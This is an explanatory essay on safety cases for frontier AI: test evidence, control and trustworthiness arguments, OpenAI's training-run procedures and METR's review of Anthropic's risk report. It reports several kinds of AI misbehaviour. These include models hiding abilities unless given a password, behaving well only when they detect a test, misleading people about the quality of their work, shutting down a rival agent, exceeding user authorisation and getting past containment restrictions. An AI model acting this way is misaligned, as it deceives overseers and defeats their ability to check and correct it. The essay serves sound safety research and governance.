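| 90% | 1.1 | 52% | 9% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 66% | 2% |
| 10% | 9.9 | 91% | 1% |
| 1% | 99 | 99% | 1% |

If an unsafe system passes a test as often as a safe one, the test gives no evidence of whether a system is safe, however high the pass rate. An unsafe model that behaves well whenever it detects a test would produce that result. In the second row, a pass is almost no evidence of safety, but a failure is strong evidence that the system is unsafe. A developer who reports only that a model passed may therefore be reporting the uninformative result of a useful test.

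Repeating tests helps only if each test is an independent chance to catch the fault. Moving from even odds to 95% would take 31 independent passes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, and running the same test 31 times wouldn't count. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the best additional evidence is something that would be surprising unless the claim were true. After a long run of successful tests, another success is unsurprising, so a different kind of check, such as code analysis, is usually worth more.

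Assessors also have to be sure what the evidence is about. Bloomfield and Rushby retell a wartime example in which the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in returning aircraft to decide where to add armour. The fuselage had more holes per square foot than the engines (1.73 against 1.11), but planes with heavy engine damage had presumably crashed and so were not counted. Abraham Wald therefore advised putting the armour where there were no holes. The Nimrod's 30 years of flying could be misread in a similar way. Its fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s were evidence of danger but had caused no alarm.

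For an emergent system, the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is how often an unsafe system would pass the test, is hard to estimate because nobody has a representative collection of unsafe systems to try. Researchers can make some on purpose and test those. The models trained on insecure code generally passed the eight standard questions despite clear harm elsewhere, so for that kind of damage a clean result on those questions has a likelihood ratio close to 1. But deliberately damaged models may be easier to catch than one that went wrong in a way nobody intended, so ratios measured this way are probably too high.

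### Does the person who decides understand the case?

A good safety case used to be fairly good evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. It is weaker evidence when deadlines are short and an AI model can write a coherent case in minutes. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) proposes making that understanding a separate part of the safety decision, with its own evidence.

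They ask for two documents. The experts write an Understanding Basis, which extends an Assurance 2.0 case. In it they explain:

- why the argument hangs together and how it is tied to evidence
- which simplifications are false but close enough to the truth for this decision
- where the case departs from what people in other fields would expect, and why.

The decision-maker then writes a Personal Understanding Statement. It covers the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be considering. For each of these, decision-makers have to show that they can reason about it, explain it, predict the effects of changes, challenge it and revise it. Suggested tests include defending the case without help from an AI model, and finding the flaw in a plausible but wrong answer from a model. Decision-makers who rely on somebody else's understanding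 have to say so and justify it.

The statement also includes a register of what the decision-maker does not understand. For the customer service agent with the daily limit, it might look like this:

| Item | How well understood | Does the decision depend on understanding it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the program enforces the £20,000 limit | Fully | Yes | Nothing more |
| How the network decides who gets a refund | Not at all | No, if the company can afford to lose £20,000 a day | Record the gap |
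| Whether the agent could get into another account | Partly | Yes | Find out, rely on someone who knows, or don't deploy |

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robot company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. Four people worked on it for 12 weeks. They began with a decision to deploy the agent and ended with a more modest one, whether to pay for further controls and evidence. Comparing the case with official guidance on human insiders also showed that nobody had considered whether the agent might influence employees.

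The results are encouraging but don't show that the extra documents caused the improvement, because the method's inventor took part and no second team worked on the same problem with an ordinary safety case. The team also designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding but did not give them to anyone, so nobody knows whether the tests can distinguish understanding from the appearance of it.

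Large companies would add a further difficulty, because a chief executive may rely on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how the chief executive could show that this chain deserves trust. They also warn that a case can become coherent because its writers have left out awkward facts. Their team looked for such omissions in its own case and found none, but this is weak evidence because a team that had fooled itself would probably report the same thing. An AI agent inside the company might also interfere with the review, for example by making the case too complicated for people to follow. The statement could also become another form to fill in, as the Nimrod's safety case did.

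Even if all that goes well, the register can only expose a gap in understanding. The decision-maker can rely on someone else who understands an item, but there may be nobody who understands the inner workings of a large network. If the decision depends on those workings, the decision-maker has to change the system so that the decision no longer depends on them, or refuse to deploy it.

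## What do safety cases for frontier AI models show so far?

In 2024, researchers began to work out what a safety case for a frontier model could contain. By late 2026, OpenAI had made safety cases part of its training process, and Anthropic was publishing risk reports that serve much the same purpose. The most persuasive arguments so far rest on what models can't yet do, so they are valid only for a short time.

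### Unable, contained or trustworthy

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible safety arguments into four categories. Most of the later work falls into three of them: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, measures around it would prevent one, or the model can be trusted not to cause one.

An inability argument concludes that a model can't cause a particular harm because it fails at an easier version of it. Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for applying this argument to cyberattacks in 2024. In outline, the developer lists the ways an attacker could use the model to do serious damage and chooses test tasks that stand in for each. Testers then give the model good tools and instructions, and show that it still fails. If every model capable of the real attack could pass the easier test, a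 model that fails the test can't carry out the attack.

That reasoning is deductive, so any doubts are about its premises. The test may not be easier, because a criminal can keep trying for months and can step in when the model gets stuck. The model may also have performed below its ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues studied this in 2024 by training models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning the models on a few good demonstrations of the task was often enough to restore the ability without the password. Fine-tuning a model before testing it therefore gives some protection against hidden abilities, but testers need good demonstrations, which they may not have for a task that no human expert can do.

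An inability argument expires when somebody improves the model, or gives it a tool that makes the real attack easier than the test.

Containment arguments, usually called control arguments, claim that monitoring and restricted access would stop even a model that was trying to do harm. They need evidence from determined attacks on those measures, and they no longer hold once a model can defeat those measures.

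A trustworthiness argument has to show that the model won't cause serious harm even though it could. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence for this if the model can recognise a test, so researchers have looked for support in the way developers train it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it. The developer trains the agent through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and gain by exposing each other's false statements. The case rests on four claims:

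- The agent has become good at debate.
- An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
- It won't become much less honest in use.
- Its work can tolerate some errors.

Training scores can support the first claim. The second needs an assurance theory, and the sketch sets out research that might provide one. The developer supports the third by continuing to train the agent while it is in use, so the argument stops holding if that training ends or no longer resembles the agent's work.

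The fourth claim limits what the agent may do. If the agent acts dishonestly in 1 action in 10,000, the chance of at least one dishonest action in 30,000 is about 95%. That risk may be tolerable if each action produces one research result that colleagues will check, but not if a single action could publish the company's passwords. Giving the agent more responsibility can therefore invalidate the argument even if the agent has not changed.

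The remaining category in Clymer and colleagues' scheme is for much more powerful systems, where the developer would defer to AI advisers with a record of good judgement. Someone would first have to show that those advisers were honest, which again requires a trustworthiness argument.

### Templates and the BIG argument

Lee and colleagues reviewed papers on AI safety cases and found that authors used the same words for different things. Two teams might mean quite different things by a "robustness claim", for example. Lee and colleagues therefore classify the claims, arguments and evidence used in safety cases. Claims may concern a property, a constraint or a capability. Arguments may be based on direct demonstration, comparison with another system, causal explanation, the weighing of risks or appeal to a norm. Evidence is sorted into seven families, including tests, expert judgement, formal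 methods and studies of the model's mechanisms.

A template sets how chosen claims, arguments and evidence fit together in a complete case, while a pattern is a smaller piece of reasoning that authors can reuse. Lee and colleagues offer four patterns for problems common with AI. Their case study is a system that helps a government assess contract bids, and the examples in this table are invented for such a system.

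| Problem | How an author might deal with it |
|---|---|
| Developers discover abilities only by testing | Testers find that the model can identify bidders from anonymous text, and add this to the list of hazards |
| There is no agreed right answer | The author compares the model with human panels |
| The model keeps changing | Each update triggers a fixed set of tests before the new version sees a bid |
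| Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable | The agency sets a limit on unexplained differences between scores, and suspends the system above it |

Comparing the model with people is the most useful of these ideas but the easiest to abuse. Suppose two human panels choose different winners in 12% of 200 tenders, and the model disagrees with a panel in 11% of another 200. The model looks slightly better, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 7 percentage points better to 5 points worse. The comparison also treats the panels as an acceptable standard, so if they favour firms they already know, a model that does the same will pass.

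A template makes cases easier to compare and gaps easier to see. Lee and colleagues also propose software that would help developers build cases, check them for completeness and store approved versions. Such a check could find a claim with no evidence attached, but the Nimrod's safety case shows that a complete set of documents can provide little assurance of safety.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli and colleagues, University of York, 2025) starts from how the system is used and describes a safety case that is balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case deals with safety alongside other ethical questions, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects the social, ethical and technical parts so that readers can trace one to another. A grounded case keeps established safety practice, including attention to context and more effort where the risk is greater.

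For a hospital that uses a general-purpose model to summarise patients' notes, a BIG argument would start with the benefits and risks to patients and staff, then cover the hazards of the whole service, such as a summary that omits an allergy, and finally what the model must do. This addresses a gap in the work on frontier models. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) want frontier developers to be able to explain why their systems are safe enough, but they don't count companies that build products on those systems as frontier developers. The hospital's supplier is such a company, and it knows much more than the model's developer about who will read the summaries. But the BIG argument still needs evidence about the model.

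### OpenAI's cases for training runs

Most of this work concerned the decision to release a finished model. The Hugging Face incident in July 2026 showed that a model could do harm before release. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks) on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

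OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company published guidelines for continuing such runs in late September. The paper calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" but says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. It names "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as the obstacle, which means that evidence about one model may not cover the new behaviour of the next.

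The guidelines call for evidence about alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should repair training tasks that reward cheating and keep the model's step-by-step reasoning away from automated graders. A grader that punished bad reasoning could teach the model to hide it. Developers should also track how often the model recognises a test, and set thresholds that block the run.

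The clearest account of the procedure is by Bu Shuqing, in Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

1. The training team completes the safety case.
2. Another team member writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
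4. During the run, an automatic pause follows if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time.

Staff must also have a plan to pause every affected run if they discover something that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

The dissent is a version of the counter-case, and the duty to answer it is probably the dissent's most valuable feature. It works only if staff can write freely. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had each been lead author on a paper about safety cases for AI. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the fired researchers' warning that the dismissals were having a chilling effect on colleagues. OpenAI denies that it punished them for speaking out and says they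 broke its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, OpenAI needs its staff to believe that a harsh dissent won't get them fired.

Three people can veto a run, but all three are senior managers of the same company and read the same case. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff. That would help if the managers share a reason to approve a weak case, such as a release date to meet.

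The pause is easier to defend, because a training run can usually stop without hurting anyone, and a false alarm wastes only time and money. OpenAI's rules, as it described them in August, aimed to have an alert issued within 30 minutes of a concern. If the concern was a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI introduced a system called Control Room, which can stop a job within 35 seconds of a decision. If Control Room fails, models in the research systems it covers stop producing output.

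These limits add up to just over an hour, so containment has to hold for at least that long without help from the people watching. One OpenAI model took roughly an hour to get past the restrictions on a public submission. The 35 seconds are about 1% of the total, so faster detection would improve safety much more than a faster switch.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, states that the company has "introduced new processes such as safety cases" and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Control Room's rules require every research job that runs AI agents to have an approved safety case. So the cases are in use, but outsiders can't tell from this how good they are. The September guidelines give internal overseers and auditors access to the cases, and promise the public the results of investigations into serious incidents.

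OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more willing to go beyond what users had authorised. This showed that OpenAI will act on bad results, and it is better evidence of a working process than any guideline, though the faults also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to cancel. A harder test would be a model that performs well and that customers want, but whose safety case has a serious gap in its argument.

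Mowshowitz calls the guidelines a good list to aim for, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One worry is that a list covers only the dangers its writers have thought of. Mowshowitz would also count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. Aviation investigators learn a lot from near misses, and AI developers could do the same, especially while they have few serious accidents to study.

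### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's nearest equivalent to a safety case is its risk report. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company plans to produce one every three to six months, covering its threat models, evidence and safeguards. Public outside review is a goal in the company's policy.

The report of 14 August 2026 covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic used internally, and it raised the company's rating of misalignment risk to "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* describes some of the reasons. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, Mythos 5 misled people about the quality of its work. When several agents had to compete for resources, it shut down a rival.

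METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July. It based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, which makes the rating of "low" weak evidence. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

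According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the review questioned the methods but affirmed that the risk is low. Readers could easily remember only that the risk is low. A correct conclusion with weak support is acceptable for a decision about July's models, since METR had its own reasons to agree. It is a poor basis for the next decision, because the argument relied mainly on the models' inability to cause serious harm, which may not hold for later models.

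METR's review came out 67 days after the report and about three months after the date the conclusion applied to. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four to seven months, it grows by 35% to 68% in three months. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 less than three weeks after the review. Outside reviewers would have to work during development to judge this kind of argument before it goes out of date.

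### Do these cases come too late to guide design?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. In conventional practice, engineers start the case when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system, but most of the AI literature is about whether a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout the design, and tests such as bird strikes are only one step in that process.

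They find faults in the arguments too. One published template puts evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument (a "warrant" in Toulmin's terms) to connect them. They also object to Clymer and colleagues' proposal that regulators turn parts of safety cases into hard standards, because a safety case is supposed to adapt to its context.

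Some of the criticisms are weaker. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside each safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases. But the ministry was considering them as a replacement for safety cases, not as an addition. OpenAI's written dissent serves a similar purpose to a risk case read alongside a safety case.

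The best reply to the main criticism is that careful decisions help less when nobody can predict their effects. An engine designer can calculate how a thicker blade will respond to a bird strike, but AI developers can't yet calculate how a change in training data will affect a model's behavior, as the insecure code experiments showed. This is partly why they have to rely on tests of the finished model, and starting the paperwork earlier doesn't give them the missing knowledge.

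That reply explains why developers need late evidence, but it doesn't justify collecting only late evidence. Researchers can measure the effects of some design choices. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models remained ignorant after further training on up to 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about the missing subject, with no observed loss of other abilities. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. A developer who had written the inability argument first would have had a reason to filter the data, and would also know that giving the model a search tool could invalidate the argument.

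OpenAI's guidelines partly address the criticism by requiring a safety case before training continues. But The Indian Express notes that they cover only reinforcement learning, so deployment needs a separate process. Feakins and colleagues warn against writing separate cases for different stages of a model's life, because choices made at one stage affect the others. For example, training that rewards persistence may later determine how an agent responds to a blocked command at a customer's office.

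They also reject a suggestion they find in work by Benjamin Hilton and colleagues, that arguments from a company's culture suit only less capable systems. A more capable model may need a more careful organisation around it, because the technical evidence is weaker. This seems right, but the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals shows how hard an argument from culture would be to support.

### Does writing a case distort the evidence?

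Feakins and colleagues report a more basic objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they harm people's ability to form accurate beliefs, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. The criticism that safety cases encourage confirmation bias applies especially to frontier developers. Their staff have to assess a new model every few months, often to keep up with a competitor, and there is no long accident record to contradict an optimistic argument.

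Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case organises evidence about risk throughout development, so nobody has to choose between safety cases and evidence. They think Greenblatt's complaint fairly describes "paper safety", in which a document only confirms a decision already made. Their reply answers the claim that safety cases replace evidence, but a safety case's author is still under pressure if their employer wants to hear that the model is safe.

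One alternative is to ask for a neutral estimate of the risk. A team that may answer "high" has less reason to ignore bad news than one asked to show that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's risk report is closer to this format, and the company raised its own rating. But METR still found the evidence far from adequate, so the format alone doesn't solve the problem.

Readers can see from an explicit argument which premises its conclusion depends on, which they can't see from test results alone. METR had to examine those premises before it could agree with a conclusion and reject much of its support. With only the test results, a busy executive might conclude that alignment training had worked when the model was simply not capable enough to be dangerous. Greenblatt's objection is therefore a good reason not to let the training team make the final judgment, but a weaker reason to stop writing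 arguments down.

### What laws and codes require

In announcing a document on legal compliance, OpenAI (2026) names two sets of rules. One is a California law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The other is a European code of practice, which helps developers of general-purpose models to comply with the EU's AI Act.

The California act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of those risks. This makes some of the evidence public, but it doesn't require developers to present a complete argument that the risk is acceptable.

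The European code comes much closer to requiring a safety case, though it doesn't prescribe the format. Developers that sign it must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose systemic risks, broadly meaning large-scale harm to the public. In the report, they must explain in detail why those risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Signing is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they meet the AI Act's requirements.

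Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will reconsider its model reports at least every six months under the European rules. It will revise them sooner if further training changes a model's abilities or a new integration increases the risk. The compliance document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, applies to released models and only in some cases to internal use, such as when a model might get round human oversight. The safety cases for training runs therefore cover a stage that this framework largely leaves out.

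The European requirement to state when a justification stops holding could be the most useful of these rules, if regulators enforce it strictly. A developer that argues its model lacks dangerous capabilities would have to list the tools, extra training and longer running times that could invalidate the argument. It would also have to explain how it would find out that a customer had supplied one of them.
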